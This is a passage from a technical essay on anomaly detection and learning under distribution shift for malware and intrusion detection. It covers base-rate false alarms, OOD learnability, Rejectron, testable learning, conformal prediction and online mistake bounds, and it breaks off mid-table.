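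Denning's premise implies that attacks are unusual, but it doesn't rule out unusual events that are harmless. On a large network, such events can far outnumber attacks even if they make up a tiny share of all harmless activity.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Axelsson worked out the consequences for a small installation with a few dozen machines, which might produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records come from attacks. The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, is

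precision = (attacks × detection rate) / (attacks × detection rate + harmless events × false positive rate)

Suppose a detector checks about a million records a day, 20 of which come from attacks. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 19.8 of the 20 attack records on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or 1.9%. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need 85 hours to check one day's alarms.

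Lower false positive rates give these results with the same detection rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

For half of its alarms to be real attacks, the detector must flag no more than about one in 50,000 harmless events. Improving its detection rate barely helps. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.94% to 1.96%.

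An alarm that is right half the time may not be good enough. There had been no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He therefore aimed for a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The few results he could find for anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times higher. These were old systems and a very small sample, so they are weak evidence about detectors built since, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

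Under his assumptions, an operator could do better by grouping the ten records of each intrusion, because flagging any one of them would be enough to catch it. If the detector flags each record independently with a probability of 30%, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one. The operator could therefore set a stricter limit for flagging records, which would reduce false alarms but make the detection rate per record much lower. In practice the records of one intrusion probably resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller.

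### Narrower detectors

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to something already seen than at finding meaningful novelty, which makes it better suited to variants of known attacks than to novel ones. They did not conclude that it is useless in security. The malware results fit their argument fairly well.

They recommended that people who still want to build anomaly detectors start from a specific threat. This means working out which attacks matter, how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do, and how hard attackers are likely to try to evade detection. The detector should then have a narrow task and features chosen for a reason. They also wanted researchers to test detectors on real traffic and examine individual alarms and misses, because a detector can score well overall by picking up on something irrelevant to security.

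Anomaly detection is easier when the task is narrow, such as checking entries in a web form that asks for a five-digit postcode. Nearly all normal entries have the same format, so a precise model of them is easy to build. An entry containing 300 characters of database commands is both unusual and suspicious, so the semantic gap is also small.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Axelsson reviewed a 1999 study by Warrender and colleagues that looked for abnormal sequences in the requests nine privileged Unix programs make to the operating system. Most of the recordings came from machines in everyday use. Two methods came close to the false positive rate he required, though he cautioned that the results depended on one way of selecting data. A single program repeats a limited set of actions, unlike the users of a whole network, who can do almost anything.

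Another approach profiles totals instead of individual events. If a link usually carries 10 million connections an hour, give or take 300,000, a flood of 5 million extra connections stands out. Maciá Fernández and colleagues tested alarms with hourly limits, which work on the same principle. But a break-in that takes three connections doesn't visibly change the total, and a simple limit may catch the flood without any learning.

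Banks also use profiles of how each customer spends. A card payment in an unfamiliar country is weak evidence of fraud, but the bank can easily ask the customer about it, so an imprecise model can be useful despite its false alarms.

### When novelty can be learned

Mathematicians study a general version of this problem, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A program learns from familiar inputs and must later recognise inputs from a distribution it has never seen. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

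Learning from normal events alone generally fails if the distributions of normal events and attacks can overlap. Suppose 1% of a network's normal events are file transfers to new servers, and 2% of all events in use will be attacks. On one network, no attack looks like such a transfer, while on another, every attack does. Flagging the transfers adds about one percentage point to the error rate on the first network. On the second, it reduces the error rate from 2% to about 1%. The training data contain only normal events, so they are the same for both networks, and the learner can't use more of them to work out which network it is on.

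Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the problem remains even if attacks and normal events never coincide, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. A learner sees only a finite sample of normal events, and any event outside that sample could be either normal or an attack. To be certain of catching every attack, the learner would have to flag everything that didn't exactly match its sample, including nearly all new normal activity.

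A gap between normal events and attacks makes learning possible. If every attack is more than a distance τ from every possible normal event, the learner can accept anything within τ of a normal training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an attack. It raises false alarms at first, but they become rarer as more examples cover the normal region.

If the normal region also has a limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are guaranteed to be enough, but the number may be enormous. If each feature has ten distinguishable levels, two features give 100 combinations and ten features give 10 billion. Real activity usually occupies a small part of that space, which reduces the number of examples needed. But nobody can guarantee a gap between normal activity and attacks, especially when an attacker imitates normal activity.

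Detection can be learnable without a gap between normal inputs and attacks if other assumptions hold. For example, Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is learnable if the two groups don't overlap and normal inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. Normal activity then can't be common right up to the point where attacks begin.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap but can otherwise take any form, standard neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The networks have better prospects when there is a limited set of familiar distributions and the unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style. The researchers conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

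### Why a strange input can look likely

Many anomaly detectors estimate a probability density, which measures how concentrated normal inputs are around each point, and flag inputs where the density is low. This method can miss inputs that are very different from the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its training images.

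Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a test of this kind with a ROC AUC of 0.064. This means that in a random pair with one image of each type, the house number would receive the higher density about 94% of the time. Other methods scored above 0.90 on the same task, so the two types of image are not hard to tell apart.

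One reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be very different from a typical sample. Consider inputs made of 3,072 independent random numbers, as many as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, but nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from that point because thousands of small deviations add up. An input of all zeros would be very unusual, but a density test would rate it as the most normal input possible. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) makes the same general point, that density alone is not enough to tell where most of the probability lies.

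Density also depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose network sessions last between 1 and 10,000 seconds, with a quarter in each tenfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, every length has the same density. Measured in seconds, a 10,000-second session has one ten-thousandth of the density of a one-second session. A detector that flags low densities would therefore single out long sessions when length is measured in seconds, but no particular length on the logarithmic scale, though the sessions are identical. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use changes of representation like this to argue that even a perfect density estimate isn't enough to guarantee anomaly detection without further assumptions.

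Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that none of this is paradoxical. The question is whether an input is more likely to come from normal activity or from something else, so the sensible test compares its densities under two distributions:

density under the alternative / density under normal activity

A detector flags an input when its probability density under attacks is high relative to its density under normal data. Flagging inputs only because their density under normal data is low is equivalent to assuming that attacks are spread evenly over all inputs. That assumption depends on the units, because a distribution that is even in seconds is not even on a logarithmic scale. An anomaly detector therefore makes an assumption about attacks, even though it was trained on none. If its owner doesn't choose that assumption, the choice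 of features and units determines it.

### Open-set recognition

A related problem is that ordinary classifiers can become more confident as inputs become less familiar. Suppose a classifier is trained on files with a single feature x between 0 and 10, and gives the probability of malware as 1 / (1 + e^(5 − x)). At x = 10 the probability is 99.3%. At x = 50 it is almost exactly 100%, although no training file had a value anywhere near 50. This happens because nothing in training penalised the classifier for assigning a class to regions with no training data.

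Open-set recognition tries to correct this by letting a classifier answer "unknown". In *Known Unknowns*, a post for the security company Sophos, Rudd explains the approach that Scheirer and colleagues introduced in 2013. Training balances empirical risk, the usual error on training examples, against open-space risk, the danger of labelling regions that contain no examples. A classifier that keeps both low assigns a known label only to inputs near training examples of that class. To set that distance, researchers can leave one known class out of training, treat it as unknown and check whether the classifier rejects it.

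Rudd gives an example of a mistake this might prevent. In autumn 2017, many security products flagged a compiled "hello world" program, which only prints a greeting, as malicious. He suggests the program was too simple to resemble anything in their training data. An open-set classifier could have marked it as unknown, which is more accurate, but someone would still have had to find out that it was harmless.

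Rudd also suggests that open-set classifiers could catch zero-day attacks, but he offers no measurements. This is plausible for an attack whose code looks like nothing in training, but not for malware whose features closely match those of ordinary software, because many harmless training examples will resemble it. Testing classifiers by leaving known classes out of training may also overstate how well they detect new attacks, since a family that researchers have already collected could be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than one that nobody has found.

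### Have deep models changed the 2010 verdict?

Kim and colleagues recently compared 14 old and new methods on 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, a public collection for testing anomaly detectors. The best, with an average ROC AUC of 0.858, was a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts complicated data into a simple distribution and can calculate exact densities. The local outlier factor, a method from 2000 that flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, scored 0.817, higher than five of the eight deep methods.

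The strange behaviour seen with images was rare in these tables. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the tables having fewer features, with weaker relationships between them. Most of the datasets had fewer than 100 features, so the result is reassuring for small sets of measurements but less so for EMBER2024, which has 2,568.

Their definition of the failure is also lenient. A poor result counts only if most other methods do better by more than a trivial amount. On a yeast dataset, the flow scored below 0.5, meaning that more often than not it rated an anomaly as more normal than a normal example. Most of the other methods scored below 0.5 too, so the case didn't count. Knowing that the alternatives were just as unreliable wouldn't help an operator who had such a detector.

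The test was easier than real use in two respects. The researchers used half of each dataset's normal examples for training and the rest for testing, so the test did not examine what happens when normal activity changes over time. They also chose each method's settings to give the best average score on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that an operator waiting for a novel attack does not have.

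An average ROC AUC of 0.858 also falls far short of Axelsson's requirement. If the scores of normal events and attacks both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with that AUC catches only about 0.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.002%. Real scores may be distributed differently, and a detector built for one narrow task may do far better. But a four-point gain over a method from 2000 doesn't make up for how rare attacks are.

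Language models may do more to narrow the semantic gap, because they can read the records around an alarm and suggest an explanation. The Gemini model that Saul and colleagues tested on sandbox reports caught 96.2% of malicious programs and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. If a second check with those error rates examined the 1,000 false alarms and 19.8 correct ones from the earlier example, about 88 false alarms and 19 correct ones would remain, and precision would rise from 2% to 18%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the only harmless events that reach the second check are those the first had already flagged as unusual.

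Sommer and Paxson's verdict therefore still looks right for a detector that has to find novel attacks anywhere on a large network. Better models still need a precise description of normal activity, and attacks remain rare however good the model is. But the verdict rested partly on the cost of investigating false alarms, and operators will be able to tolerate many more of them if automated analysts can investigate them cheaply and reliably.

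## Abstaining, testing for change and learning from mistakes

An anomaly detector can have a guaranteed false positive rate, but nobody can guarantee what share of novel attacks it will catch. A classifier that must label every input has a similar weakness when the deployment distribution Q can be anything, because an opponent can choose inputs it gets wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of programs that imitate an expert's actions, concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a program that doesn't have to commit to an answer on every input. Some guarantees therefore apply to classifiers that can decline to answer, while others require someone to supply the correct label after each answer.

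### A classifier that can abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a learner n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. The learner produces an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. The operator passes any input outside S to a person or another control. If f is the correct rule, two rates measure the result:

rejection rate on P = Pr(an input from P lies outside S)

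error rate on Q = Pr(an input from Q lies in S and h mislabels it)

A learner "PQ-learns" a hypothesis class if, for every P, every Q and every correct rule f in the class, it achieves

rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero alone, by rejecting everything or nothing. The definition limits rejections on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general. If Q has nothing in common with P, rejecting every input may be the only safe choice.

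The error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of deployment inputs, including rejected ones. If ε is 1% and the classifier accepts only 2% of inputs, half of its answers could be wrong.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs whose labels the training data leave open:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. The correct rule is in the class, so h can fit all of them.
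2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

Step 2 is an ordinary training run on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example, with the label h gives it, and one copy of each accepted deployment input, with the opposite of h's label. Rejectron uses a rule with the fewest errors on this dataset as the rival. Each rejection removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there can be at most 1/ε rejections.

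The correct rule f fits the training data, so f is a possible rival. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the batch, Rejectron could not have stopped, because f would still disagree with h too often. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so by an argument like the one behind the VC bound, it rarely rejects new examples from P.

### Intervals on a line

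Suppose each rule assigns label 1 to numbers inside some interval and 0 to numbers outside it. The training examples at 1, 2, 8 and 9 have label 0, those at 4, 5 and 6 have label 1, and h labels everything from 4 to 6 as 1. The correct interval could extend from just above 2 to just below 8. A rule with that wider interval fits the training data equally well, so if enough deployment inputs lie between 2 and 4 or between 6 and 8, Rejectron rejects those regions. Everywhere else, all the rules that fit the training data give the same label, and h is right.

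Now suppose the training data contain only harmless files, with values at every whole number from 0 to 100. Malicious files occupy an unknown interval, and h labels everything harmless. Within this range, the malicious interval must fit between two neighbouring whole numbers, because it contains no training example. If 1,000 files arrive and ε is 1%, Rejectron rejects the files in any gap that holds more than ten of them. It therefore misses at most ten malicious files.

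Rejectron rejects an attack only if it is common enough to form a cluster, so ten copies would get through. Sending one successful file thousands of times defeats a fixed classifier, but it creates a cluster that Rejectron rejects.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, where

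ε* = √(8d·ln(2n) / n) + 8·ln(16/δ) / n

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With a million examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the rejection rate is at most 1.5% and the error rate at most 3.1%. An operator using flat boundaries over the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 would need about 161 million labelled files from P and as many unlabelled ones from Q to limit rejections to 5% and errors to 10%.

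Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples. When P and Q are the same and the class contains a perfect rule, the error of ordinary learning shrinks like d/n, so halving it takes only twice as many. No algorithm can remove this difference in general. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class and a pair of distributions for which, whatever the learner, some correct rule makes the expected total of rejections and errors at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

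The requirement is harder to meet when attacks are rare. If one file in a thousand is malicious, missing no more than 5% of the attacks requires an error rate of at most 0.005%. An operator can set Rejectron to make fewer errors by rejecting more files. But even for intervals and a 5% rejection rate, the bound for a single batch requires about 42 million files of each kind.

The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule mislabels a share η of examples under both P and Q, no learner can guarantee that its rejection rate and error rate will both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

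### Letters, capitals and repeated mistakes

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm related to Rejectron on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, then prepared two deployment batches of 48,000 images each. Half of each batch consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first batch consisted of capitals. For the rest of the second, a simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel slightly changed.

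The simplified method trains a second classifier to distinguish the training images from those in the deployment batch, and rejects images that clearly belong to the batch. With a suitable cut-off, it rejected few ordinary letters and misclassified few of the images it accepted, in both batches. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the batch with capitals. But it misclassified the attacker's images because it evaluated each copy separately.

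This test was easy in one respect, because half the images in each batch were unusual. If only one in a thousand had been unusual, the second classifier would have had few examples to learn the difference from.

Telling training and deployment inputs apart can also fail when the class of rules is limited. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) considers rules that draw a straight line through the centre of a circle and label one side 1 and the other 0. Suppose training inputs lie at the east and west points, and deployment adds the north and south points. The training labels do not determine the labels of north and south, so the learner should reject both. But no line through the centre separates north and south from east and west, since opposite points always fall on opposite sides. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that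 the learned rule h labels 1 from those it labels 0. Within each group, a line can then separate the new point from the familiar one.

### Who handles the rejected inputs?

The batch guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, h and Rejectron's code and can choose any inputs. But the attacker has to choose the whole batch before Rejectron decides what to reject. An operator who must classify each file as it arrives can't use the guarantee in this form. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could still run a batch check once a day and inspect or remove images it had already let through.

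Correct labels must also stay the same, so the guarantee covers any covariate shift but not concept drift in the strict sense.

Rejections on Q can be numerous:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

On a network with a million files a day, a 1% rejection rate on P sends about 10,000 ordinary files a day to human reviewers. A company whose analysts label 80 files a day would need 125 days to check one day's rejections. If new software then accounts for 20% of the files, the bound allows up to 200,000 more rejections a day. An attacker could deliberately cause some of these by sending harmless but strange files until the reviewers can't keep up.

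Reviewers may therefore receive every novel input, harmless or not. The guarantee limits the classifier's errors, but someone else still has to recognise the novel attack. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using rejection as a substitute for representative data, because a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people may reject dark-skinned people much more often. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied examples or not using machine learning at all.

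### Certifying a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner only one decision about the whole batch. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either accepts and supplies a classifier, or refuses. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

- if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε;
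- if the inputs from P and Q have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

A learner could satisfy both conditions by refusing whenever P and Q differed at all, but the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are equal can grow exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues therefore test only for differences that could affect the rules in the class. Their main method compares moments, which are the averages of single features and of products of up to k features. If any moment under Q is too far from its value under P, the learner refuses. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

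This works for a class in which every rule has two "sandwiching" polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, with a small average squared gap between them under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If enough moments of P and Q match, the gap stays small under Q, and the fitted polynomial stays close to the sandwiching polynomials. The correct rule lies between them, so the classifier must be close to it too.

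The number of moments grows roughly as the number of features raised to the power k. EMBER2024 has 2,568 features, which gives about 3.3 million moments up to k = 2 and 1.8 trillion up to k = 4.

Klivans and colleagues use another test for rules with a flat boundary. The learner estimates the boundary from the training data and marks the region where the true boundary could still lie. It accepts if few deployment inputs fall in that region, since all the plausible boundaries classify the other inputs the same way.

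The classifier can still make many errors on an accepted batch if the correct labels have changed. When no rule is perfect on both distributions, the certificate allows an error of ε plus a constant times λ, the lowest total error of any single rule under P and Q. Klivans and colleagues prove that every such learner's error bound must depend on λ. As with the domain-adaptation bound, the operator cannot measure λ without labels from Q. Acceptance therefore means only that the classifier works on Q if some rule in the class works on both distributions.

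### What a certificate costs to compute

Most of the efficient methods assume that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) or yes-or-no features each decided by a fair coin flip. File sizes and byte counts are unlikely to follow either one. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) relaxes this assumption for some neural networks, requiring only that extreme training inputs be rare enough.

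Some assumption about P seems unavoidable. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that certifying a batch is computationally equivalent to PQ learning if P can be any distribution. A learner that refuses a batch must have found a difference between P and Q. Their method amplifies this difference and divides the inputs into regions. In some regions the learner would accept, and the others consist almost entirely of inputs from either P or Q. A PQ learner can then reject the regions that are common under Q but very rare under P.

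Kalai and Kanade had already linked PQ learning to the long-standing open problem of learning rules of the form "flag a file if it matches any pattern on an unknown list". Nobody knows an efficient way to do this. The equivalence implies that certifying flat-boundary rules for arbitrary P is at least as hard as that problem, even though flat-boundary rules are easy to learn in the ordinary setting.

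Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the correct label of any input resembling the training data, before it receives the deployment batch. PQ learning of flat boundaries is then efficient for every P and Q. For malware, however, analysts might have to build a working program with a given list of features before they could label it.

Even with a simple P, producing a certificate can take much longer than learning. One example is "monotone" rules, in which adding a suspicious feature can never change a file's label from malicious to harmless. With d yes-or-no features, each decided by a fair coin, the time to learn such rules grows roughly as 2^√d, but the time to certify them grows at least as fast as 2^(cd) for some positive constant c. With 100 features, and ignoring all constants, learning takes about a thousand steps and certifying takes about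 10³⁰.

Early certificates were also too sensitive. Moment tests can refuse a batch even when P and Q are almost identical, because a few extreme inputs can greatly change an average of products. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) removed regions that contain almost only outliers. Their learners accept batches whose total variation distance from P is up to a constant times ε. For several basic classes, the same technique gave the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in the number of features at a fixed accuracy. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) extended this to more classes by also using the classifier's labels to decide what to remove. For long lists of patterns, their method is much faster than earlier ones, provided the features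 are again fair coin tosses.

Higher accuracy still requires substantial resources. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the error guarantee for imperfect rules to λ + ε. The usual guarantee also adds the lowest training error that any rule achieves. If nothing has changed since training and the best rule has an error of 2%, the limit falls from 6% + ε to 4% + ε.

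For flat boundaries over d features and Gaussian training data, Stavropoulos's method takes roughly d^(1/ε²) time. He also proves that any method that relies on averages over the data, as most common methods do, needs at least d^(c/ε) time for some constant c. If ε is 0.1 and constants are ignored, the exponents are 100 and 10, and even d^10 is impractical for thousands of features.

Sample size is a separate requirement, and Stavropoulos shows that it depends on how well the rules in the class can fit random labels. His proof uses a test from *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) that checks whether any rule in a class has a noticeably different average on two samples, rather than whether their distributions are equal.

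### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses an existing classifier to produce a set of labels instead of a single one. It guarantees a limit, chosen by the operator, on how often the set leaves out the correct label.

The method needs a calibration set of n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and a score that measures how badly a label fits an input. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. For a new input and each possible label y, the method calculates

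p(y) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

It then returns every label whose p-value is above α. For example, suppose α is 5%, there are 999 calibration examples, and a detector gives a new file a 98% chance of being malicious. The scores are 0.02 for "malicious" and 0.98 for "harmless". If 600 calibration examples score at least 0.02 and 4 score at least 0.98, the p-values are 0.601 and 0.005, so the set contains only "malicious". For other files, the set may contain both labels or neither, and the operator can treat either result as an abstention.

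The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. All i.i.d. examples are exchangeable. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 999, its score for the correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is among the 50 highest, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument works for any classifier and any score, though a poor choice makes the sets less informative.

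This 5% is an average over all inputs, so if one file in a thousand is malicious, the sets could leave out the correct label for every malicious file. Calibrating on malicious files alone solves this for familiar malware, because at most 5% of the sets for malicious files then leave out "malicious". But this assumes that new malware is exchangeable with old malware, and novel attacks violate that assumption.

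When a new example comes from Q instead of P, the share of prediction sets that miss the correct label can rise by up to the total variation distance between P and Q, the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This distance can be close to 1 between old and new attacks. The coverage guarantee then gives no protection, and a wrong label can get a high p-value when the classifier is confident in it.

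### Conformal prediction under change

One version of the method weights each calibration example by Q(x)/P(x). This restores the guarantee under covariate shift, but it has the same limits as other importance weighting.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes α after every decision and assumes nothing about the inputs. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, it uses

new α = old α + 0.01 × (0.05 − m)

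where m is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 if it didn't. Each miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes. If α falls to 0 or below, the set includes every label and can't miss. If α reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss. These limits keep α roughly between 0 and 1, so the rises and falls must nearly cancel, and the share of misses approaches 5% for any sequence of inputs and labels. Over 10,000 decisions that start with α at 0.05, it is within one percentage point of the target.

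This adjustment requires the operator to learn the correct label after each decision. The result can also be useless, since a method could meet the target exactly by returning both labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The guarantee doesn't control which inputs the misses fall on, so they could include every attack.

### Transcend

Transcend uses conformal p-values to decide which of a malware detector's answers to trust. When the detector labels a file malicious or harmless, Transcend compares the file's score with those of known files in the same class. If the resulting p-value is below the limit for that class, the file is quarantined until an analyst can examine it. The operator sets the limits using calibration data. Lower limits mean fewer quarantined files but more mistakes among the rest.

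The original method was slow because it calculated each training file's score with a detector trained on all the other files. Barbero and colleagues developed faster versions that set aside one part of the training data for calibration, or several parts in turn. On malware collected over five years, they reported better results than earlier rejection methods.

Transcend can warn of drift but does not guarantee detecting it. Files from a changed distribution are no longer exchangeable with the calibration files, so the p-values lose their exact meaning, but a very low one is still good evidence that a file is unusual for its class. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose features look just like those of harmless apps. Such files would receive ordinary p-values and pass. Unlike Rejectron, Transcend judges files one at a time, so it can answer immediately, but if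 it accepts a wrong answer for one file, it will also accept it for every copy of that file.

### Learning without any distribution

In online learning, the learner predicts the label of each input as it arrives, then sees the correct label. The inputs need not come from any distribution, and an opponent may choose every one. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

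Suppose the class has M rules and one of them is always right. The halving algorithm predicts what most of the remaining rules predict and, after each label, discards the rules that were wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, it discards at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most log₂ M mistakes. With a million rules, it makes at most 19, even if the inputs never resemble one another.

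Without the correct labels, the algorithm would never discard a rule and could repeat the same mistake forever. This is a serious problem in security, where a missed attack may never be labeled. If the correct label comes late, the algorithm can miss every copy of the attack that arrives in the meantime.

A learner that can abstain may avoid mistakes altogether by answering only when all the remaining rules agree. But each abstention might eliminate only one rule, so with a million rules the learner could abstain 999,999 times. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work on the trade-off between abstentions and mistakes in such settings.

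If no rule is always right, the usual measure is regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. One method gives every rule a weight that shrinks each time the rule is wrong, and for each decision follows a rule chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights shrink at a suitable rate, the expected regret over T decisions with M rules is at most √(T·ln M / 2), provided the opponent fixes each input and label before the random choice. For a million rules and a million decisions, this bound is about 2,600 extra mistakes, or 0.26% of decisions. Low regret means few mistakes only if some rule in the class makes few. If every rule misses a new attack, the learner can miss every instance of it and still have zero regret.

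Counting mistakes suits security because each mistake may be a successful attack. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) takes a similar approach, bounding the number of successful attacks when attackers alter inputs in unknown ways.

### Why thresholds defeat an online learner

Thresholds on a line are among the easiest rules to learn from i.i.d. examples, with a VC dimension of 1. Yet an opponent can make an online learner wrong every time. Suppose the correct rule labels a number 1 if it is at or above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. The opponent first presents ½. If the learner predicts 0, the opponent reveals the label 1, so the threshold must be ½ or lower, and the next input is ¼. If the learner predicts 1, the label is 0 and the next input is ¾. The opponent keeps presenting the midpoint of the remaining range and revealing the opposite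 of each prediction. Some threshold always fits all the labels so far. A learner that guesses at random is still wrong half the time on average.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the class is finite. A threshold stored in 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the halving algorithm makes at most 32 mistakes. But a flat boundary over 2,568 features has 2,569 such numbers, which raises the limit to about 82,000 mistakes. There are also too many possible boundaries for anyone to run the halving algorithm on them.

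Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even intervals are impossible to learn in the harsh online settings that allow abstention. Rejectron can handle them because it has labelled examples from P and sees the whole batch before it answers, so the opponent can't use each response to choose the next input.

The methods differ mainly in what they need from the operator:

| Method | What it assumes | Guarantee | Cost |
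|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Correct labels stay the same, the class contains the correct rule, and the inputs arrive as a batch | Few errors on any Q and few rejections on P | People may have to review every novel input, and error shrinks only like √(d/n) |
| Testable learning | Some rule works on both P and Q, and for efficiency P has a simple form | Low error on every batch it accepts, and acceptance if nothing has changed | It may refuse a whole batch, and computing time rises steeply with accuracy |
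| Conformal prediction | New examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples | The set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time, for α = 5% | Some sets contain both labels or neither |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The correct label arrives after each decision | The same share in the long run, for any sequence | Labels for every decision, and sets that may be uninformative |
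| Halving algorithm | The correct label arrives after each decision, and one of M rules is always right | At most log₂ M mistakes on any sequence | Labels for every decision, and too much computation for large classes |
| Weighted random choice | The correct label arrives after each decision | Nearly as few mistakes as the best of M rules | Labels for every decision, and no protection if every rule misses the attack |

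## What reliance on a learned system can be justified

Every method in the table above fails to cover some attacks, so operators have to decide how far to rely on a detector and what else to put in place. They usually base that decision on a test result.

### What 300 trials without a miss show

Suppose a team runs 300 attacks against a detector and it catches them all. If the trials are independent and the detector's true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

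(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A detector that misses 1% of attacks has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 in a test, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. If the detector does catch all 300, the team can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 trials would lower it to 0.1%. One miss in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit for 300 trials without a miss, about 7%, because it also has to cover error rates near one half, where results vary most.

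If the 300 programs come from 30 families and the detector treats all members of a family alike, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the trials. Let v be the share of attacks in use that belong to kinds absent from the trials, and let q be the detector's miss rate on them. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − v)·p + v·q

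Clean trials lower the limit on p but are no evidence about q, which could be 100%. If 4% of attacks are of new kinds, the limits are:

| Trials without a miss | Limit on p | Limit on the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
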